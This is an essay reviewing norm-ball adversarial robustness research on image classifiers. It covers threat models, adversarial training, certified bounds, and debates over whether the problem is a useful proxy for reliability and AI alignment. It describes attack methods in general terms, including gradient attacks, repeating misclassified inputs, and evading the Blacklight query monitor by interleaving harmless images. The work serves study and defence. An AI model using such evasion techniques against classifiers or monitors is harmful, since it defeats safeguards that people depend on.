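# Norm-Ball Robustness as a Tractable Proxy for Worst-Case Reliability

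## What norm-ball robustness is and what was hoped from it

Norm-ball robustness is a property of machine-learning classifiers, and researchers study it mostly in image classifiers. A classifier has this property for a given image if it keeps giving the right answer however someone alters the pixels within a fixed numerical limit. Many of the people who have worked on it over more than a decade regard it as a simpler proxy for worst-case reliability, which means correct behaviour on every input in a stated set and not only on average. They hope that a solution to the simpler problem, or the methods found on the way, will carry over to the harder one.

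Research on norm-ball robustness grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The team took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The team called such inputs adversarial examples. An altered image often also fooled a second network trained on different pictures, so the fault could not be an accident of one training run.

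### Norms, balls and budgets

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change to the picture is another list of 3,072 numbers, written δ, which the adversary adds to the original. An Lp norm is a way to measure the size of that change:

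‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates, and the norm approaches L∞, the largest absolute change to any one pixel value.

The norm ball around an image x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most ε (epsilon), the radius. With L2 distance the ball is round, and with L∞ distance it is a box. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, fixed ε at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Computers store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows every value to move by up to eight steps. Each CIFAR-10 ball contains images that the other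 excludes. Moving all 3,072 values by eight steps gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Moving a single value by half its range stays inside the L2 ball but exceeds the L∞ limit nearly sixteenfold.

A ball is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the adversary wants, knows and may do. Usually the adversary wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and may move the image anywhere in its ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model even for work not motivated by security, because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness.

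Researchers confine the adversary to a norm ball because they need to know the correct label for each perturbed input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the ball as a way to propagate labels. If a person has labelled a picture a frog and ε is small enough, every point in the ball is still a picture of a frog, so the researcher has an unlimited supply of labelled test inputs without anyone having to look at them. This fails when ε is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.7. That figure cannot have been right, because an adversary who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

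### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the model correctly classifies every point in the norm ball around the image. The ball includes the unmodified image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Training needs a smoother quantity than a count of right answers, so researchers work with a loss L, a number that is large when the model is badly wrong. Write θ for the model's weights, y for the correct label, and E for the average over images and labels. Ordinary training tries to make the standard risk small, and the robust version puts a maximum inside the average:

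standard risk: E [ L(θ, x, y) ]

adversarial risk: E [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk equals one minus the robust accuracy. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, adversarial risk takes the worst case within each ball and then averages across images. A robust accuracy of 60% means that the adversary can cause a wrong answer on about four in ten randomly drawn images, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer on any particular image.

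The possible gap between the worst case and the average case is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "frog" if the total score is positive. A change δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the adversary does best by moving every value by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so that every term lowers the score. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no permitted change can lower it more.

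Suppose a linear model has 3,072 inputs, weights that all have size 0.01, and ε = 8/255. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so the worst change lowers the score by about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the terms mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017. The two changes have the same L∞ size, but their effects differ by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of inputs. An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore practically safe from random noise, but an adversary can easily flip its classification. Random testing would almost never reveal this danger, since the score would fall by even 0.1 in only about four of every billion trials.

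Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% after the worst change of size 0.25. Szegedy's team had earlier found that a digit classifier was still 51% accurate under random noise that left the digits barely readable to people, but adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation brought its accuracy to zero.

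Goodfellow and his co-authors went further and proposed that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this. A linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in one linear region of the network. In the paper's measurements they did not, and the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear classifier should therefore be used only to show how many small changes can add up when there are thousands of inputs.

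Adversarial testing helps measure reliability even where no real adversary exists. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate adversarial search that finds no failures is much better evidence of reliability.

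### Two bounds on one number

A formula gives the worst change for the linear classifier, but computing a neural network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Exact methods therefore become impractical as networks grow, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below.

Researchers bound robust accuracy from above with attacks, which search the ball for an input the network misclassifies, usually guided by the gradient of the loss. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image. A failed attack leaves the question open because a better search might have succeeded, so the share of images that survive is only an upper bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry's team, had an accuracy of 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under an attack with seven smaller steps, and 45.8% under one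 with twenty steps.

Researchers can also prove by calculation that no point in the ball changes the label. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a failed proof may only mean that the method was too crude.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 images survive every attack anyone has tried, and that 40 of those 70 are proven robust. Nobody knows whether the other 30 survivors are robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%. Stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound, and better proofs can only raise the lower one. Croce's group chose to report only upper bounds on their leaderboard because these are usually much closer to the true value.

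### Training against the worst case

The adversarial risk also serves as a recipe for building robust models. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make it as small as possible:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging change for the current weights, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even the most damaging change does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the computer attacks the current model, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. It then repeats this with the adjusted model and the next batch. For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved without a search, and adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁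 (0.96 in the example above) subtracted from every image's margin.

Adding random noise to the training images is no substitute for training on adversarial images, for the reason the coin-toss example showed. In tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, and networks trained on images with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. But their attack took a single step, and Mądry and colleagues later found that at large radii, a network trained this way can learn to handle the few images a one-step attack produces and still have no defence against an attack of several steps.

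Mądry's group trained against a multi-step attack, and their paper became the standard reference for the method. If the true maximum loss over all permitted changes is close to zero, no such change can fool the model, whichever attack produces it. But the attack finds only an approximate maximum, and the theorem that would justify the weight updates assumes a smoothness that these networks lack, so the case for the method rests on experiments. The experiments also showed that the method needs larger networks. A line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but separating the boxes around the points can require a much more crooked boundary. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack assigned every image to the same class.

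The results were mixed. On handwritten digits, the best network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack the group tested, at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training, and accuracy under attack was 45.8%. The group called this "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to do better.

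### The bet

None of these researchers expected real adversaries to stay inside a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would generalise. Mądry's group described robustness to well-defined adversaries as "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models". Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, left open which changes to allow, but held that the field had to confront small Lp changes in any case. Rando, Zhang and colleagues still describe the toy problem as largely unsolved in *Position* (2025).

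The hope that norm-ball robustness could serve as a proxy for worst-case reliability rests on four claims. Two of them, that it can be measured cleanly and that proofs of it are possible, would make the problem tractable. The other two are needed for it to be a proxy for anything, and one can fully accept the first two while doubting the others.

1. The problem can be measured cleanly. The adversary's goal, the permitted changes and the score are all explicit, so that rival defences can face the same test and outsiders can check the results.
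2. It can be proved. For a given model and image, mathematics can establish that no point in the ball changes the label, which testing alone cannot do.
3. Failing it reveals deep brittleness. If a change that people can barely see turns a frog into an ostrich, the model has not learned what a frog looks like in anything like the way people have, and it probably has other faults of the same kind.
4. Solving it helps with harder problems. Robust models, or at least the methods that produced them, will be of use against changes that no norm describes and in systems that do not classify images.

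## The case for solving the norm-ball problem first

### A toy problem by design

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the text of a keynote lecture to a security workshop, called the norm ball a "toy game" and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning". Geneticists breed fruit flies because they are cheap and multiply fast, even though the flies themselves have little practical use. Goodfellow wanted to know how a classifier behaves on any input, since an attacker need not send ordinary photographs. The norm ball was an easy place to start because every point inside it can be given the label of the example at its center, with no new labeling.

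On this view ε should be as large as the labels allow. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes ought to be imperceptible, and says he would rather test every possible input if he had a way to label them all. He prefers L∞ for the same reason. Among handwritten digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the closest pair from different classes that he shows is a 4 and a 9, with an L2 distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moves it by 4.8 without changing its class, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a 9. Under L∞ the noise has size 0.3 and the closest pair differs by 0.76, so a ball can include the noisy images without reaching a digit from another class.

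Goodfellow had hoped that "something simple" would solve the problem, perhaps a Bayesian network, which keeps track of its own uncertainty. Such a method would do well both on the ball, where performance can be measured, and on points where it can't, so results on the ball would indicate how well it did elsewhere. By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing, because the best defences came from training directly on the ball and failed outside it. After such training, a good score on the ball is weaker evidence of good performance elsewhere. He still thought the toy problem worth studying. He recommended indirect methods, such as training a network on softened labels to make it less confident, and in a footnote to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues he defended research on small perturbations as basic science that may bear on security later.

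Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, grant that Lp distance is an inadequate measure of visual similarity. They still study robustness within Lp norm balls, hoping that a more mature field will find ways to apply results from simplified problems to realistic ones. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also favour tractable problems for language models. They blame a decade of slow progress partly on researchers who pursued target metrics without rigorous standard tests, and so produced defences that later evaluations broke.

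Stanislav Fort (2024), in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, compares teaching machines to interpret images with teaching AI systems human values. People use examples to teach machines how they match pictures to meanings. The machines then agree with people almost everywhere, but anyone who searches for disagreements finds catastrophic ones. Fort expects the same to happen with values. He thinks the vision problem is more constrained and probably much easier, and it already has established benchmarks. He quotes Nicholas Carlini, who told an AI safety workshop in 2024 that adversarial machine learning researchers "wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", and he takes this as a reason to put more effort into vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026)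 also calls adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for misalignment.

Fort's claim that the vision problem "simply has to be solved along the way" to alignment is less secure. It would follow if the vision problem were part of the alignment problem, but a language model that never sees an image could behave well while every image classifier stayed fragile. The two problems are only analogous. That is a decent reason to try out methods on the easier one, but it doesn't guarantee that those methods will work on the harder one.

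### Three motives

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, list three common reasons to evaluate a model against an adversary. The most familiar is security, since someone may gain by slipping malware past a detector, an indecent picture past a filter or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. They are not very convinced by the best-known example, an altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, and note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to do this.

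Another reason is to find out how badly a system can behave when nobody is attacking it. Many real environments contain randomness that engineers cannot predict, and an imagined adversary represents the worst conditions that randomness could produce.

The last reason is to compare machines with people. The gap between the two is small on ordinary tests of image classification, but Carlini's group calls the gap in adversarial robustness "astonishingly large". Even where a machine outperforms people, an adversary can often reduce it to random guessing, which is worse than the most uninformed human would do. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Goodfellow makes the same point with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. People do, however, make some of the machine's mistakes when they see an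 adversarial image for only about 40 to 60 milliseconds. Fort believes that no small change would fool a person who has time to look, but nobody has tested this properly because nobody can compute gradients through a brain.

How researchers should test a model depends on their motive. Protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who cannot see the model requires a very different evaluation from finding the worst case for a car's vision system. But all three motives call for an estimate of the model's greatest vulnerability, so Carlini's group insists in every case on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

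### One failure in a billion

The argument for worst-case testing rests on a small calculation. Suppose a system fails on one random situation in a billion, and a tester tries a million of them. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009995

A tester would need about three billion trials to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and ten times as many if the fault were ten times rarer.

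An adversary searches for mistakes instead of sampling inputs at random. One calculated step against the previous section's linear classifier did damage that random noise of the same size would almost never do. Gilmer's group reports a more striking case from its earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset. The models had error rates below one in a hundred million, so a million random tests would have had at most about a 1% chance of exposing a mistake, but an adversary could find mistakes reliably.

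If a search for adversarial inputs within a norm ball finds nothing, that is good evidence against random failures only if the search is strong and the random changes also stay within the ball. For example, if electrical noise in a camera changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, a model that is right everywhere in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 will be right under any such noise. Fog or a camera that has slipped in its mount moves the image far outside the ball, where the search did not look.

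A successful attack shows that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen by chance. In a passage where he disagrees with his co-authors on Gilmer's paper, Goodfellow observes that the one-step attack leads to a set of points with zero volume. Random noise would essentially never land on those points, whereas an attacker lands on them every time. An engineer concerned only with chance failures could reasonably ignore this one if nothing else is wrong with the model, but an engineer who expects attackers could not.

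### The containment argument

Many defenders concede that real attackers will leave the ball and argue that this makes failure inside it more damning. Let B be the ball around an image, and let R be the set of all inputs that the system ought realistically to handle, given the same starting image and the same correct label. Then:

1. Every input in B is also in R.
2. The model misclassifies some input in B.
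3. Therefore the model misclassifies some input in R.

An adversary with more options does at least as well, so robust accuracy over R, which contains B, can never exceed robust accuracy over B. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under Mądry's twenty-step attack can do no better against an adversary who can make all the same changes and also rotate or recolour the picture. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails against Lp changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threats too, and that this makes the norm-ball problem "a useful exercise".

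The conclusion is narrower than defenders sometimes suggest. When a model passes the test, we can't use the syllogism to infer anything about the rest of R. Solving the problem for R also solves it for B, but that doesn't mean anyone should work on B first. Robustness in the ball might come as a by-product of a better way to learn, as Goodfellow originally hoped. The case for starting with B has to rest instead on the ball being easy to test and on methods developed there being reusable.

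There is also the first premise to check. Gilmer's group sorted attackers by what they may do, and for some of them the premise plainly holds. Consider someone who wants to post a prohibited picture on a social network. This person controls every pixel of the file, and needs only that viewers can still recognise what it shows. A change too small to alter the label will not spoil the picture, so the whole ball is available. The same goes for a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can also crop the video or add a border, and viewers will put up with it. This makes R much larger than B and leaves the syllogism intact. (Whether such people would ever bother with tiny perturbations is another matter, and a favourite point of the critics.)

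The premise fails when the attacker cannot set the pixels. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign controls only the sign's surface. The rest of the image depends on the camera, the weather, the distance and the viewing angle. The ball around a photograph of the sign includes images with a precise pattern of changes to the sky, which no sticker can produce. B and R then overlap, but neither contains the other, so a failure found in B may be one that the attacker cannot produce. Similarly, malware detectors often work on a list of features extracted from a program, and a small change to the list may not correspond to any program that runs. Carlini's group acknowledges that researchers commonly assume direct control of the model's inputs, often without stating it.

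Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), who defend norm balls in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report the complaint that the threat model is too weak, because it confines the adversary to a ball that no real adversary would stay inside, and too strong, because moving freely inside the ball takes complete control over the input. Only the second objection damages the containment argument, which already assumes that the adversary has further options outside the ball.

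The standard test also gives the adversary the model's weights, whereas a real attacker may have to guess, or may lose the account after one rejected upload. Defenders of the test reply that adversarial images often transfer from one network to another. Goodfellow's lecture includes results from Liu and colleagues, who built attack images against four image classifiers and tested them on a fifth. The fifth classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network they held out. But the changes to the images averaged about 17 colour steps per value, roughly twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so the results do not show that transfer works this well inside the standard ball.

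Where the first premise fails, a defender of the argument can still predict that a model that breaks inside the ball will probably break under physical attacks too. Mangal's group lists examples that give this prediction some support. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially made eyeglasses and T-shirts, and have used patches to make road-sign classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit. Carlini's "almost certainly" probably refers to this kind of prediction. It is inductive and depends on how different kinds of failure correlate, so a model trained to resist attacks inside the ball could be an exception, resisting one kind of attack but not the other.

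### Why keep the norms?

Even if the norm ball is only a minimal requirement, researchers could in principle study a better set of changes. Mangal and colleagues still defend the ball, though they admit that the practical effect of a decade of work remained unclear. Companies went on deploying vulnerable models, and few adopted provable defences. Their main argument for the ball concerns specification. To prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image that looks the same to a person, researchers would need a formal definition of "looks the same", and Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can supply one in general.

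The obvious substitute is a second neural network that judges similarity, but that network can also err. An adversary can look for an image that a person would consider unchanged, but that the second network wrongly rates as different and the classifier gets wrong. The certificate covers only images that the second network accepts, so it doesn't cover this one, and the user's guarantee is false. Gilmer and colleagues, who are much more critical of norm balls, run into the same obstacle. They would like a measure of whether an image has kept its content, but note that some of the best current measures rely on deep networks, whose robustness the measure is supposed to test.

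This is a good argument for sets that mathematicians can write down. It does not single out norm balls in pixel space, because other sets can be written down too, and Mangal's group gives examples. A rotation by a few degrees can change many pixel values a great deal, so the rotated picture lies far outside any small ball. Yet a rotation has only one parameter, the angle. If the adversary may turn the picture by at most ten degrees either way, the permitted angles form a one-dimensional norm ball, and researchers can look for the worst angle as they looked for the worst pixel change. The same trick works for other transformations that a matrix describes. Lecturers at MIT teach the general version, in which the adversary maximises the loss over any set of changes:

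max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

They tell students to choose Δ to suit the problem. It could be a norm ball, or the set of images that produce similar activations in an existing image network called VGG. The second option again relies on an unreliable measure of similarity.

Researchers can also keep the norm ball and change what counts as success. Zhang and Evans observe that letting a malicious program through does more harm than blocking a harmless one, while the usual definition of robustness treats both mistakes alike. They assigned a penalty to each way of confusing one class with another and built these penalties into an existing method for training provably robust networks. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the new networks made substantially fewer of the high-penalty errors under the certificate, with about the same clean accuracy. Zhang and Evans chose the penalties themselves,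 as neither dataset has an obvious security use, so the experiment shows only that the method can be adapted.

In both cases, the formulation and the training recipe carry over. Mangal's group also makes a riskier claim, that models trained for the ball are themselves better at resisting other changes, and cites findings that support it. One can accept that the mathematics generalises while doubting that the trained networks do. The group sees certification as another reason to start with the ball, since a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and proves a theorem relating certified accuracy to accuracy under attack.

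### Security or science

Gilmer's group suggested that the field stop presenting work on small perturbations as security and present it as a contribution to machine learning. The two purposes call for different evidence, so the choice between them affects how to judge the record.

If the aim is security, a defender needs to know who the attackers are and what they can change, and also how often they turn up. Goodfellow shows how the last of these can decide which model to use. Take the two CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section. The ordinary one classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, the robust one 87.3%. Assume that under attack the ordinary network gets nothing right and the robust one 45.8%. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers and every error costs the same, the two do equally well when

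95.2 (1 − p) = 87.3 (1 − p) + 45.8 p

which gives p ≈ 0.15. Below that rate the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Goodfellow's own comparison, on ImageNet with a different defence, gave a threshold of 7.1%. Such thresholds are soft. A better attack would lower the 45.8% and raise the threshold, and attackers may come more often to a model that they know to be weak. Still, a purchaser of a security product would have to think in this way, and norm-ball accuracy alone could not settle the choice.

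A scientist who uses the ball as a probe can ignore p and ask instead whether failure in the ball goes with other faults, and whether the remedies work elsewhere. Mądry and Kolter introduced their tutorial by asking for systems that are "truly reliable" instead of merely working "most of the time", and said they would treat robustness as more than a security question. Mangal's group offers a thought experiment that links failure in the ball to another fault. Two models recognise dogs. One looks at the dog, while the other has learned that dogs appear with tennis balls and so calls a cat beside a tennis ball a dog. The second model may do well on ordinary tests, but its reason is a bad one; in the group's phrase, it lacks conceptual soundness. An adversarial change is meaningless by construction, so a model that changes its answer in response must be relying on something that no person would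 accept as a reason. On this argument, robustness is necessary for conceptual soundness but not sufficient, because a model could give the same answer throughout the norm ball and still be looking at the tennis ball.

The group also expects robustness to help larger systems, such as vehicles that steer by camera, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers who prove safety properties of such systems get stronger guarantees from more accurate vision models, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the images where they are locally robust. Neither finding comes from comparing a robust model with an ordinary one in the same vehicle, and the robust model could do worse there because of a loss of clean accuracy like the one in the CIFAR-10 example.

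Some of the best early evidence for the scientific motive, the hope that the toy problem would yield useful methods, came from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Virtual adversarial training searches for the small change to an image that most disturbs the model's output, then trains the model to keep its output steady under that change. It can use unlabelled images because it assumes only that a tiny change should not matter. Goodfellow reported in 2018 that it had come first in an exhaustive comparison of methods for this task. The result was encouraging for the scientific motive, but it gives a security engineer no reason to deploy a robust classifier, because the task involves no attacker.

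## The objections: a poor proxy, and a proxy nobody could solve

Some critics of norm-ball research think its founders chose a bad problem, so that even a complete solution would have been worth little. Others think the problem was good and are alarmed that nobody could solve it.

### Games without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argued against the norm-ball problem in 2018. They surveyed well over fifty defence papers, many of which presented small perturbations as a security threat, and found the same norm-ball rules in nearly all of them. They called these rules "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

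To support the charge, they sorted attackers by what an attack has to preserve, and looked for a real product or service that each kind might threaten. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition lock anything. A spammer can send any message that still delivers the advertisement. Someone on a building's blacklist can wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary face, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match only has to keep it watchable. They found no convincing example of an attacker who must make changes that nobody can notice. An attacker might prefer a subtle change, but would use an obvious one if the subtle one failed.

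The scenarios in the defence papers were also unconvincing. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who subtly alters a licence plate gains little, because a misreading only sends the photograph to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would stop the reviewer from reading it too.

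The group also ran a small experiment on the digit network from Mądry's team, which nobody had managed to break inside its L∞ ball of radius 0.3. They required only that a person could still read the digit. One attack changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel, and the network got every image wrong. Another drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, with no knowledge of the network's weights, and the median number of tries before an error was six. By the convention that Carlini and colleagues recommend, neither attack broke the defence, because Mądry's team had claimed robustness only inside the ball. The experiment covers one network on a very easy dataset, but it is a direct test of whether robustness inside the ball extends to other harmless changes, and in this case it did not.

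An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer's group calls the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that picture again and again. Many defences make this easier, because they raise the error rate on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out the damage. If the classifier errs on a share r of ordinary inputs and the attacker has m tries, the first mistake takes about 1/r tries, and the error rate under attack is roughly

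(m − 1/r) / m

With an error rate of r = 0.02 and m = 10,000 tries, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and, by repeating it, causes errors 99.5% of the time. The attacker would need about 8 tries against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, which has 12.7% errors on clean images, and about 21 against its ordinary counterpart, which has 4.8%. Over 10,000 tries, both networks would be wrong more than 99.7% of the time.

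This is a good objection to calling robust accuracy a worst-case measure because, as Goodfellow notes, the measure uses randomly chosen pictures. But the attack works on any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, regardless of training. To hold the attacker to 5% in the example, r would have to fall to about one in ten thousand, and Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks no classifier can get r that low. He recommends models that keep changing after deployment.

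He also describes a case where the attacker really can't choose the picture. An intruder at a guarded door wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system, and risks arrest at every attempt. If the intruder can't practise on a copy of the system, the useful figure is the share of people for whom some pair of glasses would work, and a low share deters intruders. This measure has the same form as robust accuracy, with glasses in place of a norm ball.

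Goodfellow, who was first author of the 2014 paper that introduced the norm-ball metric, also co-wrote Gilmer's paper. Its account of what the metric's inventors hoped for is therefore first-hand. Goodfellow had hoped that solutions would generalise, and he co-wrote the finding that they seemed not to. But he hadn't abandoned the toy problem, as his separate footnote defending basic research shows. In a keynote earlier in 2018, he had told security researchers that the norm ball was "not a current, applied security problem".

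Defenders can therefore concede that there is no real attacker and still defend the research. Geneticists need some of what they learn from fruit flies to hold for people, even though flies don't resemble patients. This argument defends work that studied norm-ball robustness as basic science, but not papers that promised security. It also makes the failure to generalise the more serious of the group's two complaints, because a proxy needs some connection to the harder problem even if it doesn't need a realistic attacker.

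### What the effort cost

Even a proxy that teaches nothing does harm if it takes up effort that could go to other research. Mangal and colleagues, who defend the norm ball, cite an estimate that the number of papers on adversarial robustness would probably pass 8,000 by 2024, and ask whether the problem deserved the resources. Gilmer's group would rather have seen work like that of Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words to get past filters and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, but it addressed an attack that people were actually making. For images, Gilmer's group suggests collecting many kinds of change that leave the content alone, training on some and testing on the rest.

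In the forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a reader of Gilmer's paper guesses that the norm ball attracted so many people because one short equation defines the problem and working on it requires no knowledge of spam or malware. Modern Descartes' blog essay on the same paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), compares the field to someone looking for a key only under the streetlight. The comparison suits the digit experiment, where the errors lay outside the ball, but not the defences that later researchers broke, most of which failed inside the ball, where their makers had claimed to have looked.

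The same blogger asks why researchers shouldn't solve the toy problem now and generalise later, and answers that attacks can never establish that a defence works. That is true, but it overlooks proofs, which can. The charge of wasted effort is hard to assess because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done otherwise. Mangal's group credits norm-ball work with benefits in other areas, including transfer learning, where a model trained for one task is adapted to another. Even if all these benefits are real, someone would still have to show that they justify thousands of papers.

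Gilmer and colleagues also object that the best defences essentially optimise the metric directly. Most of machine learning does something similar, but the ball was meant to indicate performance outside it, and a score achieved by training on the ball is weak evidence of that. Goodfellow noted in 2018 that other researchers had broken Mądry's digit network by switching from the L∞ ball to the L1 ball, and that the certified defences of the time had the same weakness, since each certificate covered only one ball.

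This objection weakens the interpretation of a high robustness score much more than it weakens the training method. An engineer who knows exactly which changes an attacker can make, and can search through them by computer, should want to train against those changes directly. But this training gives the engineer no basis for claims about attackers who make other changes.

### The wrong models, or the wrong rules

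In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) calls the limit on perturbations "somewhat contrived" and thinks it did harm by keeping researchers trying to repair networks that may be incapable of robustness. Most current image models use convolution, which operates on small patches of the picture, and far more pixels belong to textures than to outlines. Small adversarial changes disturb the texture but leave the outlines almost intact, which may be why people, who rely heavily on shape, hardly notice them.

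Borji would remove ε from the definition. Let g(x) be the correct label of x, as an expert would give it, and f(x) the model's answer. For an image x that the model gets right, an altered image x′ is adversarial if

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

The new definition covers everything in the old one, plus rotation, blur and other changes that don't alter the class. He wants to make the problem harder so that fewer kinds of model can pass. He suggests looking to the study of human vision for new kinds, such as networks with feedback connections, and testing them on sketches, which have hardly any texture.

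Borji's advice to try very different architectures is better than his explanation. Since his definition includes the old one, any model that fails inside the norm ball also fails his test. If current architectures cannot be made robust, norm-ball tests were already enough to reveal this, and the broader test will rule out additional models only when some model passes the narrow one. The broader test also needs an expert's label for each altered image, which norm balls were used to avoid. His claim that existing architectures have no solution is a conjecture in an essay he presents as a personal view. His advice doesn't depend on any of this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also proposes a "paradigm shift" away from norm-bounded perturbations.

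*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that defences have stalled because of the rules researchers set for attacks and defences. The paper says that attacks may assume almost anything, including full knowledge of the model and unlimited tries, while defences must protect an isolated model almost perfectly against both known and future attacks. So defenders build all their protection into the model. All 31 defences of this type in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library, either filter the model's inputs or improve its performance on adversarial ones. Real systems also have logs, limits on use and staff who can block an account. Real attackers are often cruder, too. The paper cites a study of phishing web pages in which the few pages altered to evade a detector all used simple methods such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

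The group then tested a defence outside the model. An attacker usually sends many nearly identical images in a row, so they added a monitor called Blacklight, which compared each new image with the previous 50 and raised an alarm when two were too similar. They ran 100 trials with a multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 images. Without the monitor, the attack always succeeded eventually. With it, the attack succeeded 41 times against an ordinary network and 7 times against an adversarially trained one. Sending harmless images between attacking steps raised the success rate again. With 35 harmless images after each step, the attack succeeded in 25 trials against the adversarially trained network, and with longer gaps it succeeded in nearly all of them.

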